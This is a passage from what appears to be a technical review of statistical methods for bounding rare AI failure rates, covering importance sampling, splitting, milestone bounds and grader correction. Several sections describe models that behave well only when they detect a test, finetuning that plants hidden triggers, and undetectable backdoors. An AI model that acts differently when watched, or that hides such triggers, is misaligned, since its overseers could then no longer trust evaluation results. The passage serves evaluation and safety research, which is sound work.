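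The passive theorem applies to a more ordinary case, because it mainly requires a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. The paper's example is a self-driving car that rarely encountered snow in testing and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

Finetuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can also produce trigger-like behaviour that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. They then asked the model eight general questions, 100 times each, and got no misaligned answers. This gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of misaligned answers to those questions. But 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when the user asked how to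 make quick money in the maritime industry.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed examples of insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. With only 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to format its answers as Python code. When models were trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, they could still misbehave on prompts with coding cues.

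These triggers are much weaker than the ones in the theorems. The models fail on only some of the inputs that contain the cue, and the cues resemble the harmful training data, so a tester who knows that data could guess them. The team also put the harmful examples in the training data on purpose and describes its setup as small-scale and artificial. Still, nobody trained the models to give misaligned answers to general questions, with or without a cue.

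A model's trigger could also be the absence of any sign of a test, which would be rare in testing and common in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can respond to signs of a test, good behaviour in testing cannot show whether it always complies or complies only when tested. As an example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

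Commercial models are getting better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of evaluations, and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting those remarks would have suggested that recognition was getting worse.

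Evidence on whether this recognition changes behaviour is mixed. OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. That finding doesn't cover models that recognise a test without saying so.

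### When use differs from testing

A certificate can survive a change in the inputs if the tester can limit how large the change is. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use and f(x) the model's failure rate on it. If no input becomes more than w times likelier in use than in testing, then Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every x, and

failure rate in use = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ w × Σ P(x) f(x) = w × failure rate in testing.

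With w = 50, a bound of 0.1% in testing becomes a bound of 5% in use. To certify 0.1% in use, the tester would have to certify 0.002% in testing, which takes about 150,000 clean outputs instead of 3,000.

The value of w is rarely known. It is a maximum over all inputs, so a single rare input can determine it, and a sample contains little information about rare inputs. An input that could not occur in testing, such as a question about a news event that hadn't happened yet, makes w infinite. An attacker who finds one bad prompt and sends it thousands of times effectively does the same. Grouping the inputs into broad categories makes the ratios measurable, but the bound then holds only if the failure rate within each category stays the same.

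Developers can measure how much failure rates have changed in the past. Williams and colleagues compared conversations from two successive OpenAI releases across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They estimate that even if their simulation had matched the live system perfectly, the remaining difference in conversations would have made their predictions wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. In a follow-up, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict the behaviour of much newer models. Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to agentic work, such as lying about using a tool, which is largely absent from the older chats.

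These factors help with planning, but they describe known kinds of failure under past changes in use. A tester could issue a certificate that assumes the failure rate will at most triple after release, and others could then check that assumption.

Sometimes it is easier to limit the share of traffic that is new. If at most 1% of traffic comes from situations the test left out, and the rest resembles the test inputs, the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage point. This may be good enough for common failures, but a model certified at 0.1% could then fail about 1.1% of the time, eleven times the certified limit.

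### The worst subgroup

Suppose a tester divides users into twenty language groups, labels 50 outputs from each and finds no failures. For one group on its own, the 95% upper bound is 5.8%. But if the tester computes twenty separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one of them is too low can be as high as 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the twenty groups, leaving 0.25% for each. The bound for every group is then

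1 − 0.0025^(1/50) = 11.3%,

and all twenty bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The same 1,000 outputs put the overall failure rate below 0.3%.

The tester can avoid the correction by committing in advance to make a claim only if all 1,000 outputs are clean. If any language had a failure rate above 5.8%, its 50 outputs would all be clean less than 5% of the time, and so would the full 1,000. A clean test therefore supports the 5.8% bound for every language. However, if one language has a single failure, the tester can't report a bound for the other nineteen either.

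The total number of outputs is large mainly because each group needs its own sample. Certifying all twenty groups at 0.1% takes about 60,000 clean outputs under the all-or-nothing plan and about 120,000 with the Bonferroni correction. Even with 1,000 groups, the correction raises the number of outputs per group to only about 3.3 times what a single group needs.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) distinguishes certifying that a model performs well enough in many groups from flagging groups in which it performs badly. Flagging requires evidence of bad performance rather than good, so a small group may go unflagged because it has too little data. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses the word "certification" for a test whose null hypothesis is that no group differs from the target. A model passes if the confidence intervals include a difference of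 zero. Small samples give wide intervals, so having less data makes this test easier to pass, whereas it must make a safety certificate harder to obtain.

Small groups also make estimates imprecise in practice. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of patient subgroups, reports this problem for some groups that had few patients and few of the events that the models were predicting.

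### Averages over the worst cases

Testing only groups listed in advance can miss the group where a model performs worst. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the same approach as Subbaswamy and colleagues, finding the worst subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the population. Any combination of attributes, such as age, race or prompt length, can define the subgroup. In one example, the errors of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin vary markedly between groups defined by age and race together, in a way that neither attribute shows alone.

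Li and colleagues use the fact that this worst-case average equals a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share α of cases. The tester ranks the combinations of attributes by average loss, takes the worst ones until they make up a share α of cases, and averages their losses. The tester does not observe each combination's average loss directly, so a second model must predict it, and that model's errors carry over into the result. Li and colleagues add a correction for these errors, and they argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' method does not properly correct for them because its proof contains a mistake.

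For pass/fail labels on individual outputs, conditional value at risk is the failure rate among the worst share α of outputs. It gives no information beyond the ordinary failure rate r, because it equals r/α when r is at most α and 100% otherwise. After 1,000 clean outputs, r could still be 0.3%. The worst 5% of outputs could then have a failure rate of 6%, and the worst 0.3% could all be failures. The bound stays at 100% for any smaller share, down to a single input.

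Averaging over the worst cases is more informative when outputs have severity scores or when the tester compares average scores for whole prompts. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, uses the average over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure. But in a test of 1,000 prompts, that average is taken over only 50. The other 950 help locate the cut-off but provide little other information about how bad the worst cases are.

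The guarantees reflect this loss of data. For scores between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives an error bound that depends on αn instead of n, so with α = 5% the tester needs about 20 times as many outputs for the same precision. Li and colleagues also have to estimate the second model, and their error bound has a factor of 1/α, as does the bound in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026). At α = 5% that factor is 20, and if the rest of the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting it takes 400 times as many outputs.

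*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes the same waste in multi-step language model tasks. Complete runs seldom reach the situations that lead to the worst outcomes, so most of the testing budget goes to other situations. When a sample has too few bad outcomes to give a precise bound, *READY or Not* (2026) recommends reporting "insufficient evidence" and leaving the risk limit unchanged.

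### What adversarial search adds

Testers can also search for inputs that make the model fail. If they find one, the maximum failure rate over inputs is at least as high as the failure rate on that input. A search that finds none gives no corresponding upper bound, because the testers chose inputs that looked promising instead of drawing them at random from a distribution.

A tester can create such a rate by sampling runs of an automated attack. If 300 independent runs all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs succeed. This bound applies only to that attack with that amount of effort, and doesn't show what a better attack would find. A real attacker may also run the same attack 1,000 times, and could then succeed despite the low rate per run.

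The number of successful attacks is also a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see failures. Williams and colleagues tried to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model, in 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Using prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave, they got the direction right in 7 cases, about as many as by tossing a coin. They got it right in 12 using a random sample of real conversations.

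For some networks, search will provably fail. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how the person training a network can plant a secret change that barely alters the output when added to any input. This could make the network treat two very different images as a match. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find such a pair of inputs in a feasible time, even with access to all the weights. The weights also show almost no sign of tampering, because their statistical distribution is nearly the same as in an honestly trained network.

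The proof requires a first layer that compresses the input at random and stays fixed during training, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models aren't built like this, and an unexpected match between two inputs is a different problem from a dangerous answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) had already shown, for testers who see only inputs and outputs, that a tampered model can perform like the original on all but a sparse set of inputs.

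### Evidence from outside the sample

Access to a model's internals can help when its outputs look harmless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then got it to behave in a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. However, they knew what behaviour to look for because they had trained it themselves.

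*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proposes a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internals to flag inputs containing the trigger. The tester corrects the share of flagged inputs for the probe's errors, which requires knowing the probe's sensitivity. But a tester who hasn't found the trigger can't measure that sensitivity, because doing so requires examples of the trigger.

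The theorem about probes is also of little use for rare failures. To estimate the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, it requires about 99 million samples from real use and as many from testing, even with a perfect probe. One of its corrections is wrong when triggers are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs contain the trigger, the model fails on all of those and on no others, and the probe has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. The corrected failure rate on triggered inputs is then about 9%, but the true rate is 100%.

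Developers can also restrict what the model receives. If a system accepts only 10,000 possible inputs and always gives the same reply to each, people can label all 10,000 replies and find the worst one without statistics. A chatbot that accepts free text has too many possible inputs for this, but its developer can block kinds of input that the tests left out, such as file attachments, until someone has tested them. If the block works, it limits how much real use can differ from the tests.

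Monitoring after release has the advantage of sampling the inputs that users actually send. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a crucial practice because AI systems can behave variably and unpredictably. In the earlier example, with a trigger in one in 100,000 test inputs and 10% of inputs in use, a tester would need about 300,000 test outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger, while someone checking real conversations would need 29. However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, so it is best suited to failures that people can notice quickly and correct. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a monitor might first detect after the damage was done.

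## Reaching rarer failures without waiting for them

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by direct sampling takes about three million outputs with no failures, and most of them come from situations where the model was unlikely to fail. A tester who has some idea where failures are likely can sample more often there and adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the extra sampling.

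### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the stated distribution and f(x) the model's failure rate on that input. The tester draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the same input has probability Q(x). The overall failure rate is

r = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The last expression is an average over inputs drawn from the proposal, with each failure weighted by P(x)/Q(x). So the tester estimates r by adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of outputs. The expected value of this estimate is exactly r, as long as Q(x) is above zero for every input in the stated distribution that can cause a failure.

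Suppose 1% of a model's traffic is about tax law, and the model fails on 2% of those questions and on nothing else. The failure rate is 0.02%, so a direct sample of 1,000 outputs would contain 0.2 failures on average. The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 inputs tax questions, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 10 of them fail, and the estimate is

10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.02%.

Its standard error is about 0.006 percentage points. Direct sampling would need about 50,000 outputs to match that, so for this purpose the effective sample size is 50 times the real one.

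Now suppose the model also fails every time on a kind of question the tester hasn't thought of, and that these questions make up 0.1% of traffic. The true failure rate is then 0.12%. Half of the tester's draws still come from outside tax law, but there is about a 60% chance that they include no question of this kind. In that case, the tester will again report 0.02%, with an approximate 95% upper bound of 0.03%, a quarter of the true rate. If one such question turns up, its weight is 1.98, about a hundred times that of a tax failure, and the estimate jumps to 0.22%. The estimate is right on average only because occasional large overestimates offset frequent underestimates that look precise.

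A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the inputs from the original distribution, so that no weight exceeds 1/λ. But if the rest of the proposal misses the failures, only the inputs in that share can reveal them. With λ = 10%, n outputs without a failure rule out failure rates above 30/n, whereas direct sampling rules out rates above 3/n. Importance sampling is good at measuring failures that the tester can find, but it strengthens a clean record only if there is separate evidence that the failures lie among the inputs that the proposal samples more often.

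Ray and Thakkar note that methods for rare events usually produce a point estimate or an interval that is accurate only for large samples, and that neither is a certificate. However, if the weights have a known maximum, weighted samples can give anytime-valid confidence bounds, which hold no matter when sampling stops.

### Learning where a model fails

If each input either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal r, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Building it would require already knowing all the failures, so testers try to approximate it.

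Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this for school mathematics problems that current models nearly always solve. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They filled in the names and numbers in each of nine problem templates in about 100,000 ways. They tested three fairly small models. For each problem, they took a majority vote over several answers from a model and counted a wrong or tied vote as a failure.

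The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the number of cups of water was 1, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues found such patterns automatically with the cross-entropy method, which starts by choosing every value of every slot equally often. After each batch of outputs, it keeps only the failures, weights them by P(x)/Q(x) and calculates how often each slot value appears among them. The proposal then moves a tenth of the way toward those frequencies. After ten rounds, they mixed in 10% to 50% of the original distribution and computed the weighted estimate.

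The largest saving was on one template with 16 answers per vote, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite needed 156 times fewer evaluations to reach an equally narrow interval. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same template almost vanished. Voting removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which are easier to target. For all other combinations of model and template, the savings ranged from none to about 17-fold.

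On one template, the estimated failure rates were 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.0328% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three would probably score 100% on an ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions.

Some models had no failures on a template in a million draws. The cross-entropy method learns from failures, so in these cases Kim and colleagues instead reported an exact Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million at 99% confidence. That bound reaches five nines, but only by sampling a million times. The draws also reused 16 to 40 saved answers per problem, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh votes would.

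The importance-sampling intervals use a normal approximation, so they are not exact. Kim and colleagues reported savings only for settings in which these intervals contained the true rate in about 99 of 100 repeated samples. They could check this because they had separately estimated the true rate from a billion resampled votes, but a tester with a new model has no such estimate to check against.

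### Making the failure common

The cross-entropy method searches for inputs that cause failures, but a failure can also be rare because the model seldom produces a bad reply to a given prompt. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies this case in models finetuned to be safer. Its main example is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test instead.

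The first step, amplifying, reverses the finetuning. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the method computes

log p_α = log p_base + α (log p_base − log p_tuned) − a normalising constant.

Setting α to −1 gives the finetuned model, and 0 gives the base model. Positive values extrapolate past the base model and give models in which the unwanted behaviour is common.

The second step is to find a suitable α without labelling any outputs. The tester samples outputs at many values of α and measures how far they drift from the base model's. The tester uses these measurements to infer the range of α over which the logarithm of the failure rate still rises linearly, then picks the highest α in that range.

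The tester then labels 1,024 outputs at that setting. In the example, α was 4.5 and 124 outputs were failures, a rate of 12.1%. The token probabilities also show how fast each failing output becomes likelier as α increases, and the average of these speeds is the slope s of the line. The estimated failure rate at any lower setting β is

12.1% × e^((β − 4.5)s).

If the slope were 1.5, the finetuned model, 5.5 steps away, would have a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. If the average slope over those steps were 1.7 instead, the true rate would be a third of that. The method avoids the need for hundreds of thousands of direct samples by assuming that the slope stays constant.

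Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three of the direct count. The worst misses included one estimate that was about eight times too low and another that was five times too high. All the tests used short pieces of code from versions of one model. The method also needs the full token probabilities of both the base and finetuned models.

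They also applied importance sampling to the same labelled outputs, and in one secure-coding task it produced the confident underestimate described above. Direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000. The importance sampling estimate was 1.3% of that rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2% of it. The amplified model failed in different ways from the finetuned one, and none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the amplified batch. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high.

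### Splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones, so it needs no separate proposal. A one-in-100,000 event might consist of five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last. The tester runs many attempts, copies those that get through a stage, and continues from the copies.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this to unfinished replies. Suppose the tester starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and pauses after a few words. Ten look as if they might turn harmful and 990 look harmless. The tester replaces the ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The tester also cuts the 990 harmless-looking replies to 500, which share the remaining 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000, and the tester regroups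 them at the next pause. If five replies from the first group end up harmful and none from the second do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester groups the replies, though bad grouping can make it much noisier. They tested a small story-writing model that, given a particular opening, produced a toxic story 1.24 times in 100,000. The best method grouped stories by the model's internal activations early in the story and by a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient.

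Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the failure rate, so an estimate that is right on average can be far off in any one run. The copies also share their opening words, so the tester can't treat them as independent outputs when computing a bound.

Splitting has an advantage if the definition of a failure changes later. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures about seven times as common. Two methods that had learned a proposal for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low when they reused their samples for the new one. Most versions of splitting were off by no more than about 2%, because all their text came from the original model.

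### Which estimator is best depends on the penalty

To compare these methods, researchers need a way to score their errors. A score is proper if an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its honest best estimate. One proper score in earlier work has the loss

q/p + ln(p/q) − 1,

where q is the true probability and p the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. But an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and methods for rare events often return zero.

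Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general loss,

∫ (t − q) / (t + c)^a dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and a sets the balance between the two kinds of error. Setting a = 2 and c = 0 gives the earlier score. With a = 1.5, the loss is about the same for estimates ten times too high and ten times too low.

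They used it to compare ways of estimating how often a small language model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare one. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, using more than four billion random samples. One method was their own form of splitting, which works on the model's internal activations. Each round discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, then copies and slightly changes the survivors. Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives the estimated probability. If half survive each time, 20 rounds reach a probability of about one in a million.

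With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the splitting method did best on two of three models and tied on the third. When underestimates carried a heavier penalty, it lost to a less accurate method that tends to overestimate. The second ranking is more relevant to a safety certificate, because only an underestimate can let an unsafe model through. A good benchmark score shows that a method worked where researchers already knew the answer, but it doesn't bound the method's error on a new model.

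### Certain bounds for a single prompt

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester who can see these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any reply. Nazeri and colleagues use this to find a lower bound on how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt.

One algorithm treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. It repeatedly extends the most promising branch, judging by the branch's probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for known harmful replies. Once a partial reply is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the algorithm adds that branch's probability to a running total. Poor guidance slows the search but can't make the total too high. The total is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, and it holds with certainty rather than at some confidence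 level.

In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a bomb and allowed each method 1,000 tokens of text. Direct sampling found no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of 4.9% on the probability of one. The tree search found harmful branches with a total probability of about 6 in 10 million. That refutes a claim that the model fails on this prompt less than once in 10 million tries, but it can't certify that the model is safe. The result also depends on the definition of harm, which here covered any reply that named one of three chemicals.

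A tester could get a guaranteed upper bound in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracting the total from one. But to certify a limit of one in a million, the search would have to cover 99.9999% of the probability, which the model usually spreads over an enormous number of replies.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest risk from any single query grows with the number of queries. They convert the probability p that each test query elicits the unwanted behaviour into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern in which the highest score among n queries rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit this line to the ten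 highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that, on the fitted line, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million probability of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 probability. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two-thirds of its value. If it keeps falling by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

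Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the evaluation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling any replies. Measuring the chance that the model gives any useful instructions required sampling 100 to 500 replies to each query.

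Such a forecast is useful for planning but is not a certificate. In the misuse tests, the forecast for the worst query was too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. The method gives no measure of its uncertainty. It also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. If one query in 50,000 works by a trick that no test query used, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 contain no sign of it.

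### Proving part of the input space safe

Sometimes a tester can prove that failures are impossible for most inputs. If the remaining inputs make up a share w of the distribution, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate among them. After n clean outputs, all drawn from the remaining inputs, the 95% upper bound is about 3w/n. To certify a limit of ε, the tester therefore needs only

n ≈ 3w/ε,

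and if w is below ε, no sampling at all.

Ray and Thakkar do this for ordinary software. In their example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers, and an automated solver proves that the program is safe for every input below 50. Those inputs account for 99.43% of use, so each run on the remaining inputs provides as much evidence as about 176 runs on inputs drawn from normal use. For a failure-rate limit of one in a billion, the number of failure-free runs needed would fall from three billion to about 17 million. In one experiment, their method needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program met a reliability threshold, even when the threshold was extremely close to the true rate. Direct sampling still had not decided the closest cases after 200,000 runs.

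Their solver works on deterministic programs with integer arithmetic, not on language models. But the same formula applies when ordinary code limits what a model can do. Suppose an AI assistant can send money only after the user opens a payment screen, which happens in 0.5% of conversations. To certify that the assistant makes a wrongful payment in fewer than one in a million conversations, the tester needs about 15,000 conversations with the screen open and no wrongful payment, instead of three million ordinary ones. The proof that the assistant can't pay without the screen has to cover every route to a payment. If the 0.5% is an estimate, the tester must use an upper bound for it and divide the permitted 5% error between the two bounds.

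### Bounding a task by its milestones

Some dangerous tasks require an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to complete several steps in order. Here the outcome to rule out is the agent completing the whole task. A tester can start the agent at the beginning of each step and see whether it completes that step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published test from 2024 in which Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones. The agent had ten tries at each milestone and failed all 40. At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with a success probability of up to 8.8% at every milestone, because

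(1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025.

The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Forty failed runs of the complete task would have lowered the bound for a single run only to 8.8%.

An agent in use may try many times, and the risk then depends on what it loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts at individual milestones, such a run can begin in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

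(B − 3) × 0.00006.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends that to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The chance is then up to 0.8% with ten attempts and 1.2% with eleven, so the same record supports only ten.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To certify that the chance of completion over a million attempts is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 1,200 clean trials if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

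All of this assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the tester's prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test doesn't check it. An agent that learns from its failures would violate it, and so would one that succeeds at every step whenever some hidden condition holds, such as a server having a weak password. If that condition holds 8.8% of the time, the agent completes all four milestones 8.8% of the time, not 0.006%. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a milestone or find another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates from milestones can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

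### Checking so many outputs

Nearly all these methods need an automatic way to recognise a failure. Kim and colleagues compared votes with known answers on up to 100,000 problems per round. Liu and colleagues had to score unfinished replies, and Nazeri and colleagues checked every branch of the tree as it grew. Reichherzer and colleagues used a parser and automated tests, but people could label the 1,024 outputs they used for each estimate in about 17 hours, at one a minute.

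A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but for lies or dangerous advice the tester usually has to rely on a grader. A method that searches for failures will then also find the grader's mistakes. When failures are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the cross-entropy method could learn a proposal that mainly produces more of them. A kind of failure the grader always misses would never influence the proposal or count toward the estimate, however many outputs the tester drew.

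## Correcting an automated grader with a small set of human labels

Grader labels cost so little that a tester can collect millions of them, but collecting more doesn't correct the grader's systematic mistakes. The grader in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, flags about 1.1% of outputs when the true failure rate is 0.1%. With 1,000 graded outputs, the usual 95% interval around that 1.1% runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%. With 100,000 it runs from 1.02% to 1.15%, and with 10 million from 1.08% to 1.10%. The true rate lies outside all three intervals, and the extra labels only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

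Whether a grader overstates or understates the failure rate depends partly on the rate itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which a grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out. In terms of failures, it is the failure rate

false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + miss rate),

where the miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. Below that rate the grader counts too many failures, and above it too few. For the grader above, the two cancel at 9.1%. A grader that misses half of all failures and flags only 0.1% of acceptable outputs has its tipping point at 0.2%, so if a model fails 1% of the time, this grader will report about 0.6%.

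To correct the count, the tester needs some outputs with both a grader's verdict and a human label. The tester can use these outputs in two main ways.

### One set of data for every method

Suppose a tester wants to certify that a model fails less than 22% of the time. That limit is far too lax for a serious failure, but a common failure makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The tester draws 10,500 outputs at random, runs the grader on all of them and has people label 500, also picked at random. The 500 come out as follows:

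| | Human label: failure | Human label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader flags the output | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Grader passes the output | 20 | 360 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Of the 10,000 outputs without human labels, the grader flags 2,330, or 23.3%.

The human labels alone give a failure rate of 100/500, or 20%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an estimate, is 1.8 percentage points. Correcting the automated grader is worthwhile only if the resulting estimate has a smaller standard error.

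### Inverting the grader's error rates

Write r for the failure rate, s for the grader's sensitivity, f for its false-positive rate and G for the share of outputs it flags. In these symbols, the relation given earlier for the share flagged is

G = f + (s − f) r,

and solving for r gives

r = (G − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. It dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It subtracts the flags that the grader would raise if the model never failed, then divides by the number of extra flags that each failure adds. In the example, s is 80/100, or 80%, and f is 40/400, or 10%. The estimate is

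(23.3% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 19.0%.

All three inputs are uncertain. If the 500 human-labelled outputs include n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable outputs, and the grader alone labels N others, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[G(1 − G)/N + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

This gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which is worse than ignoring the grader. The 10,000 grader labels contribute only 8% of the variance, and the rest comes from measuring the grader's error rates on 500 outputs. Even unlimited grader labels would therefore lower the standard error only to 2.0 points.

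Lee and colleagues work out when this correction gives a better estimate than using the same human labels directly. If the grader is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs, and grader labels are unlimited, the correction is never better when the grader is less than 85% accurate. At 90% accuracy, it is better for failure rates between 17% and 83%. Even at 99% accuracy, it is worse when the failure rate is below about 1%.

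The corrected estimate is also unreliable when the divisor s − f is small. This divisor, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often. If it is 0.2, the formula multiplies every error in the numerator by five. The result can also be negative if the measured false-positive rate exceeds, by chance, the share of outputs flagged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the index before trusting any corrected estimate.

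### Measuring the average error instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Let h be the human label and g the grader's verdict, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(average of g over the N grader-only outputs) + (average of h − g over the n human-labelled outputs).

In the example, the grader missed 20 failures and raised 40 false alarms among the 500 human-labelled outputs. The average of h − g is therefore (20 − 40)/500, or −4%, and the estimate is

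23.3% − 4% = 19.3%.

This estimate is right on average. The first term has expected value G, the grader's true flagging rate, and the second has expected value r − G, so their sum has expected value r. This holds for any grader, even one that flags outputs by tossing a coin, provided G is the same in both sets of outputs.

Since the two sets don't overlap, their variances add up:

G(1 − G)/N + Var(h − g)/n.

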